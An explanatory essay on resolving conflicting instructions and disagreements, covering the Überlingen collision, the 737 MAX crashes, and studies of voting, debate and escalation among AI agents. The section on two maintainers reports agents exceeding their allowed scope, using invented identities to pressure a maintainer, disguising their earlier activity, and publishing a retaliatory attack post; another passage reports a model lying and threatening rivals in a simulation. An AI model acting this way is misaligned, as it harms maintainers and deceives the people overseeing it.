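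Which side wins a disagreement also affects whether people later discover a mistake. If a project merges bad code, its users may report the fault, but if it rejects good code, nobody runs it and the mistake goes unnoticed. If a radiologist wrongly rejects a flag, the error can come to light when the patient returns with a clot. But if the radiologist wrongly accepts a flag, the patient takes blood thinners for a clot that never existed, and a clear scan a month later looks like successful treatment.

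## Accidents and incidents caused by contrary instructions

An accident report covers a single disagreement in far more detail than hospital databases or edit histories do. Investigators can often reconstruct the disagreement second by second, and they know how it ended. A good report can therefore show that a mechanism is real and how it unfolds, but not how common it is, because investigators don't open a case when a pilot receives contrary instructions and lands safely.

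### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's air accident investigators pieced together the next minute from cockpit recordings, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer, and set out the result in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). (BFU is the German abbreviation for their bureau.)

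Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates from the replies whether any of them is on a collision course. A first warning, the traffic advisory, prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange messages, without input from the crews or the controller, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If both computers first choose the same direction, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one switches.

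| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend 1,000 feet quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend; both aircraft begin to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down |
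| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if it had been the only one. The distances below are rough estimates of the vertical gap there would have been between the aircraft as they passed. They assume that a crew following TCAS takes 12 seconds to reach the standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute, as the Boeing's crew did, and then holds it. The estimate for a descending Tupolev and a level Boeing uses the Tupolev's actual descent.

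| | Boeing descends, as TCAS instructed | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS instructed | about 1,400 feet | about 700 feet |
| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed | collision | about 1,100 feet |

BFU found that the controller gave the instruction too late to guarantee the prescribed separation. But it was fatal only because the Boeing's crew was correctly following an instruction from a different source.

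The Tupolev's crew had several reasons to follow the controller. His instruction came first, and the pilot was already pushing the nose down when TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The airline's manual called air traffic control "the main and major condition" of avoiding collisions. It also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory, yet listed the response to "climb" as a recommendation. The manual required pilots to obey the ground warning system if it contradicted TCAS, but gave no clear rule for a conflict between TCAS and a controller. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS Pilot's Guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which BFU thought pilots could reasonably read as putting the controller first.

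The two pilots at the controls had also never followed a real resolution advisory, and their airline had no simulator with TCAS on which they could practice. They could see the Boeing's lights, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's altitude by eye on a dark night.

The copilot seems to have been the only one who understood how important the advisory was. He had no official function on that flight and was sitting behind the pilot at the controls. The airline's documents and the aviation ministry's named different commanders, one the pilot in the left seat and the other the instructor in the right. Like the security agent in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiment, the copilot voiced a correct objection but had no authority to act on it.

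The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any advisories. The Tupolev's crew never reported theirs, and the Boeing's crew couldn't report theirs for 23 seconds, partly because the radio channel was busy. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

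### The priority rule and how often pilots follow it

In the analysis section of its *Investigation Report May 2004*, BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure was for the crew to follow the advisory without delay and then tell the controller. It rejected the option of asking the controller about the contradiction first, because the conversation could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft. Escalation to a person worked well for Anthropic's agents with incompatible programming tasks, but it doesn't help when the person needs more time to decide than the parties have.

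A near miss in Japan had already exposed the problem on 31 January 2001, when a trainee controller confused the flight numbers of two Japan Airlines jets and told the wrong one to descend. That jet's TCAS advisory was to climb, and the other's was to descend. The first jet's captain had already started down and kept going, so both aircraft descended. They narrowly missed each other after he took last-second evasive action, which injured about 100 people. Japan published its investigation eleven days after the Überlingen collision, MiGFlug reports, and asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to give TCAS priority. ICAO did so in November 2003. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, stated after the BFU report that TCAS advisories take precedence over everything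 except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

The main justification for the rule is that TCAS gives the two crews compatible instructions, so each crew can predict what the other will do. The rule doesn't depend on TCAS making better decisions than controllers. The rule about which side of the road to drive on has a similar justification. A driver who switches sides, even for a good local reason, is dangerous because everyone else is relying on the rule.

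Obeying an unnecessary advisory also does little harm, while disobeying a necessary one may kill everybody on board. BFU notes that a correct response to "descend" should change the force on the aircraft by only about a quarter of normal gravity, and the crew can return to its original altitude afterwards.

Pilots still often fail to follow resolution advisories correctly. *What's Going On Up There?*, by the Eurocontrol analysts Drozdowski and Michalski, reports on a study of nine million flight hours over the core of Europe. Pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly, and for 58% they flew in the opposite direction or didn't follow the advisory. The most recent edition, by Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), reaches the same general conclusion, but the data are older than the date suggests, since Eurocontrol had already presented a one-year assessment of this size in September 2020.

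The 58% overstates how often pilots defied the system, because the category "not followed" includes crews that climbed or descended too slowly, according to the slides of that presentation, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020). *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), reports that crews moved in the direction opposite to the advisory in 34% of all cases. That leaves about 24% in which the crew did too little or nothing.

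FlightGlobal reports that for instructions to climb or descend, the kind issued at Überlingen, correct responses never exceeded 30% and opposite responses reached 22%. Opposite responses must therefore have been more common for other advisories, such as instructions to reduce an existing climb. Many responses improved with time, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly after twelve seconds, which was a third of the time between the advisory and the collision at Überlingen.

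Airliners very rarely collide over Europe, so nearly all of these mistakes must have ended harmlessly. The summary page *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* acknowledges that the researchers didn't look into why pilots failed to comply. Some may have been following a controller, while others may have been startled, or seen the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to move. The figures show that agreeing which instruction has priority doesn't ensure that pilots will follow it, but they don't show how often a contrary instruction was the reason.

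The same page reports that an average of 50 aircraft a day were flying for longer than the rules allow with TCAS set to issue warnings but no instructions. These crews get no resolution advisory to disobey, but another aircraft's TCAS can't coordinate an avoidance manoeuvre with theirs.

One remedy is to reduce how much the pilot has to do. Airbus promotes a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and to the guidance on the pilot's display. This should reduce slow and opposite responses to TCAS advisories, but it is only a good idea if pilots should follow those advisories.

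### The Boeing 737 MAX

Always trusting the automation would have been disastrous on the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both crews had been struggling with MCAS, an automatic system that could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's large engines changed how it handled when its nose was very high.

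The aircraft had two vanes, one on each side of the fuselage, that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right, according to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019). MCAS used the left vane's reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not close to stalling. Comparing the two readings would have shown that something was wrong, but MCAS did not compare them.

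The captain used a switch on his control column to stop each push and bring the nose back up, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he let go. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

When MCAS and a pilot repeatedly move the tail in opposite directions, the pilot must fully reverse every MCAS movement to stop the tail from drifting, and the pilot can tire while MCAS cannot. Suppose MCAS tilts the tail by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 2 degrees. After five rounds, the tail has moved a net 2.5 degrees, as much as if the pilot had left one MCAS movement uncorrected.

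Boeing had also left MCAS out of the main manual for flight crews, so the Lion Air pilots didn't know about a system that would resume a few seconds after they stopped it. The night before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely. But they left these steps out of their maintenance log entry, so the next crew didn't learn of the solution.

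By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the American regulator had told airlines to respond by cutting power to the tail's motor. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail's manual wheel against the force of the air. The power then came back on, apparently because the pilots wanted the motor's help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. MCAS was acting on wrong information, and the pilots had the right to override it but no practical way to do so in the time available.

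Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two vanes and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, and that is enough here because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. Doing nothing would not have been as safe at Überlingen, because the aircraft would have met at the same altitude if both crews had ignored all instructions.

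The accidents therefore don't show that people or machines should have priority in general. Priority should be set for each system and situation, based on what each party can observe and what happens if it is wrong. TCAS had accurate altitudes for both aircraft and coordinated their escape, while the Tupolev's crew had to judge distances in the dark. MCAS acted on one faulty reading, while the MAX pilots were flying in daylight and could see that the nose was dropping. Crews can also refuse TCAS's advice, but MCAS acted first and the pilots had to undo the result.

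### Two maintainers and the agents they refused

Disputes over software move more slowly, and maintainers of public projects reject many pull requests from AI agents without trouble. But in two incidents in 2026, an agent, or somebody acting through one, responded to a refusal by pressuring the person who made it.

The first official report of such a case is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, submitted harmful code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. When people questioned the change, the agent used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, and altered its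 earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The agent argued for accepting the code because it was pursuing the exercise, so its arguments were meant to get past the maintainer and weren't evidence about the code. The two weren't disagreeing about whether the code was good. If the maintainer had treated the invented supporters as independent opinions, that would have been the kind of mistake that makes voting among copied agents unreliable.

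The maintainer had no way of knowing that the contribution came from a government test. AISI can't say with certainty when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and its analysis gave mixed results. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't complete the exercise within the permitted scope. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed.

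AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. One of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine used Mythos 5, which would be about a fifth of the 43 runs with that model. This fraction is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

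The other case, from February 2026, happened outside a test, but the evidence for it is weaker. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors. The agent's account then published a long post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh explained in his reply, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), that matplotlib requires the involvement of a person who understands each change. The project adopted this policy to cope with a surge of poor contributions from coding agents.

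The two sides were arguing about different questions. In *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) claimed that the change made a calculation 36% faster and complained that nobody had reviewed the code. Shambaugh was applying a rule about who may contribute, so a faster calculation could not resolve the dispute. The agent could have proposed that matplotlib change the rule, or asked the person running it to take over the request. Instead, it searched Shambaugh's past work for signs of hypocrisy and published what it found.

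The request, the refusal and the post are well established, because the account's own posts and Shambaugh's agree that all three existed. Whether a person directed the attack is much less certain. In a follow-up under the same main title, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), he reports that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. He takes this as good evidence of autonomy. Such constant activity does make it unlikely that somebody was typing everything by hand, but an agent could have been just as active if its operator had sent it one message telling it to retaliate.

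The operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces the operator's statement, which denies ordering the attack or reviewing the post before it appeared. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. Nobody has independently verified the statement. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. These are personal estimates by the target of the attack, though he had examined the evidence closely. Press coverage doesn't resolve the question either. The news site Ars Technica withdrew its article on the case because it contained quotations that an AI tool had invented, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated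 Article*.

If the operator's statement is accurate, the agent's instructions had ruled out the most obvious way to settle the dispute, which was to ask the operator. When the agent mentioned comments on its pull requests, the operator usually told it to respond by itself and not to ask. The file that defined its personality included instructions not to "stand down" when it was right and not to let people or other AI systems intimidate it, but also not to be unpleasant. The agent may have written the line about standing down itself, since it was allowed to edit the file and the operator didn't know when the line was added.

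Another example suggests that encouraging agents to stand firm can make them aggressive. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. It left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Agents need some firmness to avoid being easily manipulated, but they can't work under anybody else's rules if they treat every objection as an attack.

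### Priority, time and missing information

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule about whom to obey, only seconds to decide, and a controller who didn't know about the advisory. The MAX pilots had minutes and the authority to override the machine, but nobody had told the Lion Air crew how it worked. Both maintainers had clear authority over the software and as much time as they needed, but they had no way to find out who was behind the agent and ask that person to intervene. Anthropic's agents with conflicting tasks also did not at first know each other's instructions.

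Better information for the controller would not have been enough at Überlingen. Aircraft can now send their advisories to the ground automatically, which is how Eurocontrol confirmed the ones it studied. If the controller had seen the Tupolev's advisory the moment TCAS issued it, he would have had seven seconds to notice it, understand it and hold back his second instruction to descend. He would also have needed to know that the advisory took priority. If the crew had had a clear rule to follow the advisory, they could have climbed even if the controller never knew about it.

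The maintainers did not need to know as much, because the software stays unchanged while a pull request is unsettled. Neither agent got its code accepted, even though one maintainer faced invented supporters and the other a public attack. If a project let agents merge changes automatically unless somebody objected in time, it would lose this protection, and its maintainers would be more like a pilot who has to keep undoing a machine's actions.

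## Tests of methods for settling disagreement

A fixed priority rule, such as the one that tells pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, settles a conflict in seconds, but only if somebody foresaw the conflict. Agents with more time can vote, argue, look for the source of their dispute or ask a person. Researchers have tested most of these methods on questions with known answers, so the evidence is much better for disagreements over facts than for those over plans, interests or values.

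### Voting

To hold a vote, someone puts the same question to each agent separately, counts the answers and adopts the most common one. If three agents are each right with probability p and err independently, the majority is right with probability

p² + 2p²(1 − p).

The first term covers cases where the first two agents are both right, and the second covers cases where they disagree and the third agrees with the right one. With p = 0.9, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so it makes 28 errors in 1,000 patients, compared with 100 for a single agent.

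Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have an old scar that looks like a blood clot. Each agent gets 80 of these patients wrong, but only 20 of the other 900. Each still makes 100 errors in total, but voting now does little to reduce them.

| Number of agents | Majority's errors if agents err independently | Majority's errors if the scars mislead them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 28 | 91 |
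| 101 | almost none | 100 |

The 101-member panel is right about nearly every patient without a scar but wrong about every patient with one, because the scar misleads most of its members each time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows more generally that, as one model answers each question more times, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. A larger panel therefore can't correct a mistake that most of its members make.

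*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair, because an organisation that hasn't tested the models doesn't know which one is best. A vote may still beat a model picked at random.

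At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The paper describes the 98.4% figure as a sign that the models collectively knew the answers, but it doesn't show that a better way of combining their answers could have produced many more correct answers.

### Debate between models

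In the usual form of debate between several models, each agent first answers alone. The agents then read each other's answers and reasons and answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote decides the final answer. Debate is meant to let an agent with the right answer persuade the rest. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, this is a reasonable hope in areas such as mathematics, where an agent can present a correct step that the others can check.

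In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with having each agent revise its answers alone, which takes less computation. They formed teams of ten copies of a small language model and gave them difficult arithmetic problems and exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. In the debates, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine before revising its answer. In the control condition, agents had the same opportunities to revise but saw only their own earlier answers.

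| Model and task | Accuracy after revising alone | Accuracy after debate | Right answers that agents abandoned in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 61.0% | 58.8% | 6.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 48.3% | 20.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 41.0% | 39.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 66.7% | 60.7% | 12.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 65.3% | 62.0% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 47.7% | 45.0% | 21.4% |

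Debate was less accurate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also required processing two to three times as much text. On arithmetic, the Qwen teams did better after reading reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading each other's reasoning about the problem they were solving.

On the exam questions, Qwen agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna infer that the exchange helped individual agents and that the final vote undid the gain. But these percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If 60 agents in 100 start with the right answer, about 8 of them abandon it and about 8 of the other 40 find it, so the number of right answers stays about the same even before the vote.

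Debate may work better than this experiment suggests, because the models were small and each agent saw at most 140 tokens (roughly 100 words) of another's reasoning, which is often too little to check an argument. The 70% figure for Ministral is far from typical.

However, other studies have found the same weakness. *SLMJury* (2026) had three small models debate whether an answer was correct. When they disagreed at first, wrong agents talked the correct agent out of its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, partly because the agents usually agreed from the start. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority finished right more than 97% of the time, but majority pressure also discouraged agents from correcting mistakes. Debate is therefore most reliable when the majority is right at the start, in which case a simple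 vote would also find the answer.

An agent that gives in to its peers may be following the crowd, or it may be persuaded by a bad argument. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tried to separate these explanations. Of 487 answer changes in one group from a five-agent debate, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. The researchers then showed agents a single peer's wrong answer, with no crowd to follow. Agents adopted the answer 22.6 percentage points more often when it came with wrong reasoning about that question than when it came alone. The researchers had picked cases where agents were easy to sway, so the size of the effect won't apply to ordinary debates. But the result suggests that hiding how many agents support an answer would solve only part of the problem.

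Promising agents a payoff for each correct answer doesn't seem to stop them from abandoning right answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), they switched from right to wrong about as often with the promise as without it, or in many cases more often. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing each other's mistakes. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate but wasn't selected as the final answer.

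### Agreement that lasts

A fixed number of rounds can also end the discussion at the wrong time, because a majority can form and then dissolve. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. A system that stopped there would return 17, which is wrong. After the agents read each other's reasoning, one corrects its error and the answers become 13, 17 and 13.

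The Aegean protocol accepts an answer only if enough agents hold it for enough rounds in a row. If the requirement is two agents for two rounds, the protocol rejects 17, which has a majority for only one round, and accepts 13, which gains a majority in round two and keeps it in round three.

The number of rounds then depends on the problem. Ruan and colleagues found that agents needed about two rounds to converge on school mathematics and about four on harder competition problems, so a fixed limit of three would waste effort on the first and end discussion of the second too early. Aegean also stops waiting for slow agents once enough others agree. Ruan and colleagues report that this cut the average delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20 while accuracy stayed within 2.5% of other methods, so Aegean's main benefit is speed.

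Ruan and colleagues also prove that the quality of Aegean's answers never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes that an agent who reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. They tested this assumption by showing a weak model, Llama 3.1-8B, the solutions of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. They concluded that it holds in practice, but their own figures contradict it. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of the competition problems, while Llama solved only 54.4% after reading its solutions, so on at least 15% of the problems Llama read a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer. The agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study also violated the assumption whenever they abandoned a right answer.

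Waiting for a stable majority therefore filters out accidental agreement but not shared mistakes. Agents misled by the scar would all agree in both rounds.

### Structured resolution

"Debate" has another meaning in research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge, and neither may concede. Critics worry that this rewards persuasiveness over honesty. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at a machine learning conference in July, borrows an alternative from human mediation.

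Two expert models that disagree take the following steps:

1. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise or step that their disagreement depends on.
2. Each reconsiders how likely the two answers are, then keeps its own or adopts the other's.
3. Each writes a new argument, and they repeat the process until they agree or reach five turns.
4. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

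Similarly, if an emergency doctor and a colleague disagree about admitting a patient because one of them thinks a scan is too blurred to trust, they could look at the scan again without rechecking the rest of the record.

Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two experts had answered correctly. The table shows accuracy averaged over two pairs of experts, two judges and three sets of questions.

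| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading the experts' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after structured resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the expert that was right more often | 64.6% |

Structured resolution clearly beat debate, but debate was a weak baseline. Exactly one of the two experts was right on each question, so a judge who tossed a coin between their answers would have scored 50%. An organisation that knew from past results which expert was better could have scored slightly higher than structured resolution by always following that expert.

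The protocol can end in three ways. The experts may agree on the right answer, agree on the wrong one (an "agreement trap"), or still disagree at the last turn, which Jiang and colleagues call disagreement collapse. Collapse occurred in no more than 4% of disputes for either pair, but this rate doesn't measure how often the experts agreed on the right answer. The judge nearly always accepted whatever they agreed on, so an accuracy of 62% implies that more than a third of the disputes ended in an agreement trap, in which an expert that had started with the right answer gave it up.

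The traps were most common on the hardest questions. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 debated questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the judges were right about 38% of the time, compared with about 57% after reading the same models' separate arguments. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with separate arguments.

The experts seem to have been about as confident, on average, in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their confidence would not have revealed the traps. Jiang and colleagues converted "high", "medium" and "low" confidence to probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and scored each expert by the squared gap between that probability and the outcome. The scores averaged about 0.1 when the experts settled on the right answer and 0.5 when they settled on the wrong one. An expert would get the same scores if it reported high confidence 80%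 of the time and medium confidence otherwise, whether or not it was right, though Jiang and colleagues read the scores as good calibration on the right answers and poor calibration on the wrong ones.

Structured resolution suits disputes about facts between honest parties. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and don't deceive, and they say that a dishonest model could defeat their protocol as easily as it could defeat a debate. The protocol also wouldn't obviously help two agents whose instructions conflict, since both may have the facts right.

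### Disagreement as a signal

All the methods so far try to remove disagreement, but it can also be used to decide which cases a person should see. In *Arguing Machines* (2019), Fridman, Ding and colleagues paired an AI system with a second one that other developers had trained for the same task. When the two gave different answers, a person decided.

The method was tested with two image-recognition networks on 50,000 photographs. The networks disagreed about 11,645 of them, or 23.3%. The table shows how often the final label was wrong and how often the system's five best guesses did not include the right label.

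| Method | Wrong label | Right label not in the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Main network alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| A person checks 23.3% of images at random | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| A person checks the images on which the networks disagree | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Disagreement was therefore much better than chance at identifying the images that needed checking. But Fridman and colleagues assumed that the person is always right. If the person mislabelled one image in twenty, the first error rate would be about 11.9% instead of 10.7%. The other errors are images that the person never saw because both networks gave them the same wrong label.

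Fridman and colleagues also compared a Tesla's Autopilot with a second steering system, using 420 hours of driving. From the difference between the two steering angles, they predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether Autopilot would hand control to the driver, or the driver would take it, within the next five seconds. But they measured this accuracy on equal numbers of moments with and without a handover. The recordings contained about 6,500 handovers, so the periods around them made up less than 3% of the driving. If the system is wrong 9.6% of the time both when a handover is coming and when it isn't, only about one warning in five would come before a handover. Drivers who learn that most warnings are false may start to ignore them.

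The same idea works between people and machines. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI system judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. Suppose people are right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and all err independently. The procedure is then right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the system alone and 89.6% for a majority of three people. It needs the second person in only 26% of cases.

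Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to existing judgments about skin cancer, faked videos, world events and criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI system alone in all six datasets. Even if errors are independent, people who are right 80% of the time can improve on a system only if it is right less than about 94% of the time. Above that, the second person overturns more of the system's right answers than its wrong ones. There must then be another reason to keep a person involved, such as having somebody who can answer for the decision.

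Counting votes also can't show whether a disagreement comes from a factual mistake or a difference in values. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, introduced in the first section, tried to distinguish the two by comparing the agents' reasoning as well as their conclusions. In the study, Wawer and Chudziak gave 600 comments from a hate-speech dataset to five agents that ran on the same model but had different instructions, such as to focus on harm or on free expression. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove each comment. The researchers then proposed a default response for each combination of agreement or disagreement in reasoning and conclusions. The table shows these responses beside the human annotators' average disagreement (from 0 to 1).

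| Agents' conclusions | Agents' reasoning | Comments | Human disagreement | Default response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 118 | 0.35 | Decide automatically, but keep the different explanations |
| Same | Similar | 24 | 0.64 | Decide automatically |
| Different | Different | 382 | 0.75 | Seek more context |
| Different | Similar | 76 | 0.78 | Ask a person |

The last row is based on the idea that agents who describe a comment in the same way but reach different conclusions probably weigh values differently, so more information won't settle the matter. The idea is sensible, but the data hardly test it. Human disagreement was almost the same in the last two rows (0.75 and 0.78), and the researchers didn't test the difference separately. The second row is concerning because the system would decide those comments automatically even though people disagreed about them a good deal.

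The method found 85% of the comments that people disagreed about most, but only 40% of those it flagged were in that group. These figures imply that it flagged about 70% of all comments. Flagging 70% at random would have found about 70% of the most contested comments, so the method was only modestly better than chance. Wawer and Chudziak call their check preliminary. They used a single dataset and a crude measure of similarity between texts, and one model given five sets of instructions may vary less than independent agents would.

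### Formal argumentation

Formal argumentation makes the structure of a dispute explicit. Someone lists the arguments, records which ones attack which others, and applies fixed rules to work out which arguments stand. Consider three arguments about a patient:

- A: Admit him, because the diagnostic system found a clot.
- B: The system's finding is unreliable, because the scan was blurred.
- C: The hospital repeated the scan, and the second one was sharp.

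B attacks A, and C attacks B. One common rule is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeat with those that remain. This rule accepts C because nothing attacks it, rejects B because C attacks it, and then accepts A because its only attacker has been rejected. The doctor can see that the result depends on C and check the second scan. A vote that counted one argument for admission and one against would not show that dependence.

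If two arguments attack each other and nothing else bears on them, this rule accepts neither. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) uses an extension in which each argument promotes a value and each party ranks the values. An attack fails for a party who ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Suppose the patient replies that he should go home because he wants to be with his family. His argument and A attack each other. A doctor who ranks safety first discards the patient's attack and accepts A, while the patient, who ranks being with his family first, discards the doctor's attack and accepts his own argument. The method doesn't decide between them, but it shows that they disagree about how to rank the two values, not about the scan.

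Kampik and Nieves also measure how close the parties are, so that they can act without agreeing completely. In their example, three managers are choosing among three projects. The first wants all three, the second wants only the second and third projects, and the third wants none. If the company does the second and third projects, the first manager gets what they wanted on two projects, the second on all three, and the third on one. Their average satisfaction is 2/3, the highest that any choice achieves. The measure helps with disagreements about plans if the manager who wanted no projects will accept two.

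The main weakness is in the step before the rules apply, because people don't write their arguments as lists of attacks. A language model can extract them from ordinary text, but as Mirsky and colleagues point out, the formal method's guarantees then depend on how accurate and complete the extraction is. If the model misses C in the example above, B stands, A falls, and the method produces the opposite recommendation while looking just as rigorous. Even an extractor that gets each of the three arguments and two attacks right with a probability of 95%, independently, reproduces the whole dispute correctly only 77% of the time. With twenty arguments and attacks in total, that falls to 36%.

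A model may also omit expressions of doubt, turning "the scan looked a bit blurred to me" into "the scan was blurred". Mirsky and colleagues recommend that systems link each argument to its evidence and let people correct both the arguments and the connections between them. Kampik and Nieves tested their software on synthetic data and describe existing applications of value-based argumentation as somewhat academic, so it is still unclear how well the method settles real disputes.

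### Escalation to a person

Any of these methods can leave a dispute that a person has to settle. The agents then stop, state what they disagree about and what each proposes, and wait for someone with authority over both. Unlike the truces that some of Anthropic's agents negotiated among themselves, this procedure leaves the decision with someone entitled to make it, but it takes a lot of work.

If 1,000 agents each raise one dispute a day and each dispute takes ten minutes to settle, people have to spend about 167 hours a day on them. That would occupy 21 people for eight hours each. With only 20 people, the backlog grows by 40 disputes a day and reaches 1,000 after 25 working days. Doubling the number of agents could quadruple the load, because each agent would have twice as many others to conflict with.

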